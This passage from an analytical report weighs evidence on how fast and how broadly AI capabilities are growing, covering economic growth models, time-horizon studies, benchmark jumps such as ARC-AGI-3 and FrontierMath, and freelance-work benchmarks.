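The cost of covering new fields could rise or fall. Laboratories tend to choose the easiest fields first, and the remaining ones may have little data and no quick way to check answers. But computing is getting cheaper, and methods developed for one field may save work in the next. Lambert's belief in rising costs is based on experience training models, and the leading laboratories publish too little about their spending for outsiders to check it.

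### Ordinary work and economic growth

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make an economic argument for breadth. They expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary jobs, because the economy spends far more on those than on research and development. They reject the common view that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up R&D.

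Their evidence comes from growth accounting, a method that divides economic growth among its sources. Workers can produce more per hour because they have more machinery and buildings to work with, which economists call capital deepening. They can also produce more because the economy gets better at using what it already has, which economists call total factor productivity. Erdil and Barnett use American figures for roughly 1988 to 2022, when output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year:

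| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Private research and development | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public research and development | 0.2 | 10% |
| Everything else | about 0.55 | 30% |

"Everything else" includes better management, learning from experience and the spread of know-how between firms. Total factor productivity grew 0.8% a year. Research and development accounted for about half of that growth, but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. American investment is split similarly, with about $5 trillion a year going into capital and $1 trillion into private research.

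The output elasticity of labour is about 0.6, so 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. Erdil and Barnett estimate that this is five times the effect of 10% more research. Companies also have a weaker incentive to automate research than other work, because most of the benefits of research go to other firms and to consumers.

The growth figures probably understate the role of research. Firms buy more machinery partly because new technology makes it worth buying, so some capital deepening results from research. In a standard growth model where capital has an elasticity of 0.4, each point of productivity growth eventually adds another two-thirds of a point of growth through extra capital. Including that effect would raise the share of growth attributed to research from about a fifth to about a third.

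Erdil and Barnett also consider an assumption much less favourable to their case, in which research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, the elasticity for research is about 0.3, only half that of labour, so their claim about total value is fairly robust.

It is less clear that the first AI workers would be most valuable in ordinary jobs. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the elasticity of output to labour in general is five times its elasticity to research, but total spending on labour is 20 times spending on research labour. An extra dollar of research labour could therefore raise output by up to four times as much as an extra dollar of labour in general, although some of that gain depends on laboratories and equipment.

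The difference is even larger for AI research. The 20 million AI workers that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run would add roughly an eighth to the American workforce of about 170 million, but they would multiply the research staff of the leading AI companies thousands of times. An average taken from decades of slow growth in research is weak evidence about the effect of such a large increase, so the argument depends instead on whether AI research can accelerate by itself and whether AI can do it early.

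### Whether AI research would come first

Erdil and Barnett consider a software intelligence explosion unlikely because they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to slow progress, a constraint that Whitfill and Wu studied. They note that, among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, which suggests that experiments matter for software progress.

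Erdil and Barnett illustrate the possible limit with an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery is about 0.7. If researchers and computing had equal weight and the same elasticity, and computing stayed fixed, even infinitely many researchers could increase the combined research input only about fivefold. But factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, and they admit they know of no good estimate for AI research.

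Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job requires most of the abilities that other jobs do. An American survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judged that an AI could do six of these with abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others involve work like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, or planning and directing a study. They found a similar pattern when they had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations.

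They conclude that an AI able to replace a researcher would have to use ordinary software, cooperate with people and keep a long project on course. An AI with those abilities could also do many routine office jobs, so automation should reach much of the ordinary workforce before it fully takes over research.

The medical example doesn't transfer well to AI research, which involves no tissue samples or toxic materials. But the argument about long projects and cooperation still applies. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* adds that AI research depends on taste and good ideas, and that nobody really knows how to train a model to have either. Large projects also contain a lot of work that fits no obvious category, so a list of research tasks will tend to leave it out.

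Critics of Erdil and Barnett accept that AI research is difficult but give several reasons why AI might take it over early anyway. AI researchers earn very high salaries, and if the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will want to use them where human labour costs most. Mistakes also matter less in research, since a laboratory can discard 99 bad ideas and keep one good one, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time. Finally, few regulations require humans to do the research.

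These are good reasons to expect companies to try to automate AI research early, and to expect unreliable systems to be useful there sooner than in surgery. They do not show that AI can manage a research project lasting months.

Another criticism is that Erdil and Barnett focus on full automation, while AI might speed up research long before it can replace a researcher. They anticipated this objection and argued that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and coding assistants had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. That was reasonable evidence in early 2025, but capable coding agents were then very new, and most organisations had not yet changed how they worked to use them.

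Critics also think that even if Erdil and Barnett are right about which kind of automation will make the most money, another kind may change the world more. Governments that fear falling behind might automate research on AI, chips and weapons first, because this would increase their power more than automating shops and offices. A cure for cancer could be worth far more to patients than it adds to economic output.

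There may also be a feedback loop between a software-only explosion and an economy-wide one. AI could help design better chips, which would ease the compute shortage that Erdil and Barnett expect to stop a software explosion. They accept that AI could speed up chip production, but only after companies have deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably more widely. Critics think automating research on chip technology could start this loop earlier.

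### From computing power to explosive growth

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model turns the economic argument into a simulation. It links investment in AI to the share of tasks that AI can do, and links that share to economic growth.

The simulated economy invests part of its output in chips and in research that improves chips and software. The model multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the software to get effective compute, so a tenfold increase in each raises effective compute a hundredfold.

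GATE then assumes that larger training runs, measured in effective compute, produce AI that can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. The user can choose how much effective compute AI needs to do every task. Computing power also runs the trained AI systems, which work on the tasks they can do while people concentrate on the rest. This raises output, so the economy can invest more in the next round.

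A much simpler economy, in which labour is the only input, shows why both the share of tasks and the number of AI workers matter. Suppose all tasks have equal weight, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and an AI worker is as productive as a person. If AI can do a share $f$ of the tasks and there are $C$ AI workers for each person, output compared with an economy without AI is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{f^2}{C}+(1-f)^2}$$

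as long as AI does all the tasks it can and people do the others.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 10 AI workers per person | Output with 1,000 AI workers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 3.6 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 93 times |
| 100% | 11 times | 1,001 times |

In the bottom row, people work alongside AI on the same tasks. When AI can do only a tenth of the tasks, running a hundred times as many AI workers adds almost nothing to output. When AI can do 90% of them, the same increase raises output more than eightfold. Wide coverage therefore makes additional computing far more valuable, which gives investors a reason to buy more.

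Growth can then become explosive even if AI research never accelerates on its own. Today, an economy can build machines much faster than it can add workers. With elasticities of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 32%. Once AI can do nearly all work, building more computers also adds labour, so the economy can double both labour and capital, which doubles output. The larger economy can then build more computers. If productivity also rises as the economy grows, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output, and growth keeps accelerating until something else runs short.

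Erdil and Barnett think economic growth could eventually be at least ten times as fast as today. If the world economy now grows by about 3% a year, ten times that rate would double it in less than three years instead of about 23. They call this a "general automation explosion". It is far more dramatic than the steady progress Lambert expects, and the feedback runs through the whole economy rather than a few AI laboratories. They expect people to see it coming, because AI would first displace workers in many industries over several years or even decades.

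GATE's most uncertain step is from effective compute to coverage. Nobody has observed an economy in which AI does half of all tasks, let alone 90%, so the model's users have to assume how much compute that would take. The model also assumes that enough compute will produce the necessary abilities. If Narayanan is right that AI will often have to learn inside real organisations, larger training runs will not be enough for many jobs, and the growth GATE predicts will come later or more slowly.

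## Whether gains arrive in jumps or evenly across tasks

GATE's users have to assume how the share of tasks AI can do rises with computing power. A gradual rise would give workers and governments years of warning, while a sudden one might give them only months. The evidence seems mixed. In the broadest survey of AI on ordinary text-based work, models improved steadily on almost all tasks, but on some difficult tests, scores went from nearly zero to nearly perfect in little more than a year.

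### Sixty thousand ratings of ordinary work

Mertens and colleagues ran the survey at the MIT FutureTech research group. Their preliminary version of April 2026 covered over 3,000 tasks, and the July revision covers 6,648.

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to judge which of 18,786 tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%, and about 63% qualified. They then used GPT-5 to turn the qualifying tasks into scenarios of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed for an answer. They gave the scenarios to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with instructions to answer in no more than 700 words.

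The raters were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic and then scored answers from five models. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. The scores ran from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see the work:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful without substantial or complete rework |
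| 4–6 | Useful after editing |
| 7 | Usable as it is, and meets the minimum requirements |
| 8 | Usable as it is, and as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable as it is, and better than an average worker's |

Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because raters had failed attention checks, given implausible times or contradicted themselves. That left 60,845 ratings. They count a score of 7 or more as a success, because the answer would need no editing. Across all models, 60% of answers succeeded, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

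Raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median estimate was just under three hours, and a tenth of the estimates were 25 hours or more. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. On the fitted curve, the success rate is about 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours).

The best models improved at about the same rate on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, their success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Gains were also similar across most job families. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide.

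Large models beat small ones by a wide margin on short tasks but by much less on long ones. The researchers suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine their parts, which larger models don't get automatically.

### What a doubling of the time horizon is worth

The success-duration slope is $b$ in this version of the time-horizon curve, where $p$ is the chance of success and $T$ is the human time:

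$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log_{10}T$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. A 60% chance means odds of 1.5, because success is one and a half times as likely as failure. The slope $b$ determines how much the odds change when a task is ten times as long.

In the MIT data $b$ is -0.27, so a tenfold increase in length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.27}$, or about 0.76. A 60% success rate drops to 53%. Mertens and colleagues also fitted this curve to METR's original data and got -1.08, which multiplies the odds by 0.34 and would lower a 60% success rate to 34%.

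METR's data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon. The paper reports a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies a slope of about -2.3 for that model. The figure of -1.08 is probably shallower because it combines models of very different strength. In the MIT data, most individual models have slopes close to the combined one, so the two studies' slopes differ more for single models than for all models combined.

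When a model's time horizon doubles, it does two-hour tasks as well as it used to do one-hour tasks. How much this helps with any given task depends on the slope. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length:

| Slope | Success after one doubling of the horizon | Success after tenfold growth | Doublings needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.27 (MIT) | 62% | 66% | 22 |
| -1.08 (METR, models combined) | 67% | 82% | 5.5 |
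| -2.3 (METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 75% | 94% | 2.6 |

Each doubling of the time horizon adds about 2 percentage points to the success rate in the MIT data and 7 or 8 in METR's combined data, so a doubling time means little without the slope of the success curve. The MIT horizon doubles every 2.7 months, while METR's, measured on its enlarged set of tasks, doubles every 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023. Yet starting from 60%, a year at the MIT pace raises success to about 69%, while a year at METR's pace with a slope of -1.08 raises it to about 79%. Mertens and colleagues themselves prefer to measure progress by success rates, because a nearly flat curve can produce a very short doubling time even when success rates barely improve.

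MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes METR's findings as models going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in just a few years. By the same arithmetic, success on a task would rise from 5% to 95% in about three years with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope and a doubling every 131 days, and in about 14 years at the MIT pace. Even METR's crashing wave would therefore allow some warning, though much less than the MIT pattern would.

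### Why the two slopes differ

Some of METR's tasks take a person only seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, while the MIT survey had no tasks that short. Near-certain success on such short tasks could make METR's slope look steep, so Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest ones and refitted the curve. The slope barely changed, from -1.08 to -0.99.

Errors in the reported durations are a more serious concern. If raters guess badly, some short tasks end up among the long ones, which flattens the curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect and found that the median error would have to be 5.5-fold to flatten the slope from -1.08 to -0.27. In METR's (2026) analysis of its own task lengths, about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true value, which implies a typical error of about twofold. Survey raters may be less accurate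 than METR's researchers, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues accept that some flattening may remain.

Careless ratings would also flatten the curve, but they could explain the whole difference between -1.08 and -0.27 only if about three-quarters of the verdicts were no better than chance. That is hard to believe after so much screening. Smaller errors in both durations and ratings could still account for a good part of the difference.

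Mertens and colleagues think the most important cause may be the kind of work. In a program, each step often depends on the steps before it, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Length matters less for a memo, which can contain a weak paragraph and still be usable.

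Yet subject matter alone can't explain the difference in slope, because computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT survey have a slope of -0.29, almost the same as the average. The test setup may also matter. METR gives an AI agent a computer, lets it work through many steps and usually checks the result automatically, while the MIT models wrote a single answer, which a person read.

A scenario can also make a long job much shorter. Someone who needs 20 hours to plan a staff reorganisation may spend most of them finding out who does what and which changes people would accept. A 150-word scenario supplies those facts at once, which removes much of the difficulty, probably most of all for the longest jobs. Raters confirmed that the scenarios were realistic, but a realistic scenario can still leave out most of the work.

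Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that self-contained tasks exclude work with files, software or repeated conversations. They respond more convincingly to worries about the 700-word limit, pointing out that about 84% of answers were shorter than 600 words and that a tight limit would hurt long tasks most, making the slope steeper.

They also say that their results do not apply to all human work, because they kept only tasks that GPT-4 classified as suitable for language models. This filter probably raises the average success rate, but its effect on the slope is harder to guess. The newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, so the results can't show whether the agents of 2026 have changed the pattern.

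METR's slope also has problems. The current suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. This abrupt drop may reflect the small number of tasks in each group as much as the model's ability.

However, most of the known errors make METR's curves too flat. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted slope shallower. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, which implies that the slope steepened from about -1.4 to about -2.1. Errors in METR's task lengths also flatten its curves. The steep slope in METR's data is therefore unlikely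 to be caused by the fitting method.

METR also found that one common slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model. This agrees with the MIT finding that newer models have nearly the same slope as older ones. In both datasets, better models mainly shift the curve without changing its steepness.

The MIT results are only partly reassuring, because AI research is much closer to METR's tasks than to a written answer about staffing. AI could take over AI research quite suddenly even if gains spread gradually across office work.

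### Smooth averages and sudden tasks

Average success across 100 tasks can rise from 60% to 70% because each task becomes ten percentage points more likely to succeed, or because ten tasks go from certain failure to certain success while the other 90 stay the same. The MIT survey can't distinguish these cases because it has only one answer from a given model to a given scenario. It shows that gains were even across task lengths and most job families, but individual tasks may still have changed abruptly.

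METR runs each model several times on each task, so its data do show such changes. As with GPT-5, results near the limit of a model's horizon are often all or nothing. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows what can happen between versions. METR lists six publicly available tasks that the older model did not always complete:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
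| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Speeding up a coding model's answers, in the Rust language | 25% | 100% |
| A small study of scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| A local research question | 0% | 0% |

Four of these are machine-learning research tasks, which METR rates at eight hours of human work each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research tasks. METR thinks the gains are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is generally good at problems where a program has to optimise something. Without the public tasks, though, the model's horizon falls by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven, so a few sudden successes can change the overall figure a lot.

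METR's data also contain evidence of even progress. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. But on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points over roughly two years on both the messier and the less messy half, so the gap between them did not widen.

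This comparison covers only fairly tidy work. The average task had about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15.

### How steady progress looks on a hard test

A test can turn steady progress into an apparent leap. Suppose a model's underlying ability improves by the same amount every three months, and each improvement multiplies its odds of solving a problem by about 2.7. Starting from 5%, its scores would be:

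| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The first improvement adds seven points, the third adds 23 and the last adds seven again. Someone who looked only at months 3 and 15 would see the test go from hopeless to easy within a year. The line bends because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%.

Test designers make this more likely by choosing problems slightly too hard for current models. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. Scores then tend to rise fastest soon after the test appears. If the problems are also of similar difficulty, models start solving many of them at about the same time.

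Researchers have had a similar argument about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones, seemingly without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

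Suppose a model is given a sum with a ten-digit answer and gets full marks only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%, and at 99%, to 90%. A score that gave credit for each correct digit would rise more gradually, from 80% to 99%.

Mertens and colleagues say only that scoring may explain part of the apparent jumps. But usefulness can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, because someone who needs a correct total gains nothing from nine correct digits if another is wrong. METR similarly points out that some tasks are worth automating only when the success rate is at least 98%. An employer may therefore have no use for a system through years of steady improvement and then adopt it quickly.

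FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, looks like an extreme case of a jump. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The tests differed, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty questions may have lowered the first score.

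An S-curve can explain why the middle of such a climb looks sudden, but not why the whole climb took only 14 months. On the odds scale, the score rose about 14 times as fast as success in the MIT survey. This may be partly because the problems were similar in difficulty and partly because progress in mathematics was unusually fast. The first and last scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

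### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of scoring

ARC-AGI-3 offers more detail. It consists of simple puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Ordinary people can solve all of them. When it launched in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give later results:

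| Model | Score | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 3.9 |

The gains seem to accelerate sharply when measured in percentage points, but they are roughly even when measured by the odds, with the last gain smaller than the two before it. Using odds means treating the scores as chances of success, which is only an approximation because ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a model plays. The comparison still shows how much an impression of acceleration can depend on the scale.

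The scoring rule exaggerates improvements. A model's score on each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed, squared, up to a maximum of 100%. A model that needs four times as many actions as the person scores about 6%. If its successor needs twice as many as the person, it scores 25%, and if the next model matches the person, it scores 100%. Each halving of the number of actions quadruples the score. The rule has a sensible purpose, since it discourages models from trying everything until something works.

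Changes outside the model can matter as much as a new model. The official ARC-AGI-3 test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the game, Sol scored 38.3% instead of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with both changes Sol solved all six levels of one game, though no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

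François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted settings like these as fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. Software built for the benchmark does not meet that standard. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

Training aimed at the test may also have helped. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although his results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, in which case only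 part of the gain would carry over to other problems.

In late October 2026, an EconoTimes article still gave Astra's September results, which were 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's system. According to the article, OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, which compares AI work with human work in 44 occupations. A GDPval result would have been better evidence of whether the leap in puzzle games came with a similar leap in ordinary work.

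### Steady ability, changing speed

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is designed to overcome the limits of single tests by combining many benchmarks. It jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. As models master one test, harder tests can extend the scale.

The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the trend since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at about 14 points a year, even though scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply over the same period.

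This is good evidence against treating each spectacular result as a leap in general ability, but weaker evidence that ability grows at a constant rate. The index has no natural unit, so a 16-point gain at the top of the scale may reflect a larger or smaller improvement than the same gain lower down. The pace has also changed at least once, as Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

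Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on whether it is measured against time or against the inputs to AI development. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption sets no limit on how fast ability may rise from one month to the next, because automated research could make those inputs grow much faster.

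A performance explosion could satisfy this assumption. If each doubling of research effort brought the same modest gain, but the doublings came every week instead of every year, a graph of ability against effort would show no jump, yet people would see a year's worth of progress every week. A smooth curve in the MIT survey or the Epoch AI index can't rule this out, because both cover a period in which people still directed the research.

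## How uneven abilities are across fields, and whether gains carry over

AI in the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or even days if measured by chess alone, according to a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites as a warning. The same machines could do almost no other intellectual work. An explosion in AI research could stay narrow in the same way. It would become general only if the improved AI systems were also better in other fields or could learn them quickly.

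### Time horizons in nine fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time horizon to nine existing benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, programming, visual computer use, video, robotics and self-driving cars. METR relied mostly on published scores, many of which gave only one overall percentage for each model.

To turn such a percentage into a horizon, METR estimated how long the tasks take people. It then assumed that extra length makes a task harder by about as much as in its own software tests. With $h$ for the horizon, and $p$ and $T$ as before, the success curve is then

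$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.6\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 T).$$

Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.8. METR looked for the $h$ that would produce the model's actual score. If every task took two minutes, a score of 40% would mean a horizon of about 75 seconds, and a score of 80% would mean about ten minutes, five times as long as any task in the test. METR warns that many of its horizons are extrapolations like this, and that each one is noisy.

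Task length had little effect on performance on some benchmarks, so METR left them out of the main comparison. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

Models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and programming, but only about two minutes in using a computer by sight. METR's announcement, which Orban (2025) reposted in *jolting hypothesis confirmed*, gives a median doubling time of about four months across the benchmarks, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. But the study itself puts the slowest doubling time, for Tesla's software, at about 20 months.

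The four-month median covers different fields, while METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months was for software. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show a change of pace in any field, though Orban took it as proof that progress had sped up.

For the question of whether progress will become general, different growth rates matter far more than different levels. Here are three imaginary fields with figures close to METR's:

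| Horizon today | Doubling time | Horizon after two years | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 4 months | 107 hours | 55,000 hours |
| 2 minutes | 4 months | 2.1 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 2 minutes | 20 months | 4.6 minutes | 16 minutes |

The larger five-year figures are only illustrative. The second field starts with a horizon 50 times shorter than the first, which puts it just under two years behind. The third starts with the same horizon as the second but can still do only short tasks after five years. If most fields resemble the second, uneven abilities only delay general progress. But if important fields resemble the third, AI could do years of programming work and still be unable to drive reliably.

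METR could not say which is more common. Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every field it examined, but very few of those were fields where AI is weak. The benchmarks test almost none of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. People may also build benchmarks mainly where they expect rapid progress, which would make progress in the typical field look faster than it is.

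### Computer use since 2025

Using a computer by sight was METR's clearest example of a weak field, and AI's later progress there gives a rough check on whether weak fields catch up. The main benchmark, OSWorld, consists of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs. After each task, a script checks the state of the computer to determine whether the task succeeded. People complete a little over 70% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. In May 2025 the best AI score was 42.5%, according to Ho. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 83.4% by September 2026.

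If every task had the median length, METR's formula would put the horizon at about 80 seconds in the first case and 12 minutes in the second. By this crude estimate, the computer-use horizon grew ninefold in 16 months, doubling about every five months. That is close to the pace of METR's software horizon, and computer use did not catch up with software.

Misplaced mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that OSWorld's designers examined, so better tools alone might have closed much of the gap. Dong still finds clicking errors among the failures of current agents. OSWorld-Pro has over 300 tasks, divided into more than 2,800 intermediate goals. Opus 5 scores 75.7% under this stricter scoring.

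Longer tasks remain much harder. When OSWorld 2.0 launched in June 2026, the headline result was full completion of 20.6% of tasks. In August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported a score of 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. Vellum notes that OSWorld 2.0 can be scored by full completion or with partial credit, so the two figures don't show that agents improved from 20.6% to 73% in two months. An agent that did four-fifths of every task but finished none would score 80% with partial credit and 0% for full completion.

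*OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes another new test, published in late November, of long tasks on computers, phones and the web. Agents again performed significantly worse than people.

### Freelance projects and office work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to measuring whole jobs. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had done the work for pay. They include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

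To count as a success, an AI's work must be at least as good as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three trained evaluators inspect the files and the majority decides. A nearly finished building plan gets no credit. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The most common problems were amateurish quality and missing or unfinished parts.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has the same three figures.

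Better models account for only part of the gains. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the limit for the July results was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The results therefore show what AI can do for a client with these resources, but they overstate how quickly the models themselves improved.

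The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole projects, grew about 27-fold in 13 months. In the MIT survey of written office tasks, the best models' odds grew only about 1.6-fold over a similar period. Whole projects were far behind short written answers but have gained on them quickly. But the odds rose even faster on FrontierMath, so mathematics pulled further ahead of both. Whether the gap between strong and weak fields is narrowing depends on which fields one compares, and no study has measured it across most of the economy.

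In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate did not fall on freelance projects that take people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models finished some pieces of digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, tasks a skilled person does quickly. So a time horizon measured on software does little to predict which freelance jobs AI will do next.

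OpenAI's GDPval counts success similarly, by asking experienced professionals whether they prefer the AI's work or a person's without telling them which is which. Its recent results are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval. The company Artificial Analysis runs a variant that gives models points, and Vellum reports 1,853 for Fable 5.1 and 1,723 for Fable 5. These scores show that the newer model is better, but not how much of its work an employer could use.

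An AI system can meet most of the requirements for a piece of work and still leave someone else to finish it. Epoch AI tried AI on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch AI's requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

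All these tests leave out a lot of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need conversations with the client, physical work or months of waiting for results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed it together with GDPval and a third benchmark, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession.

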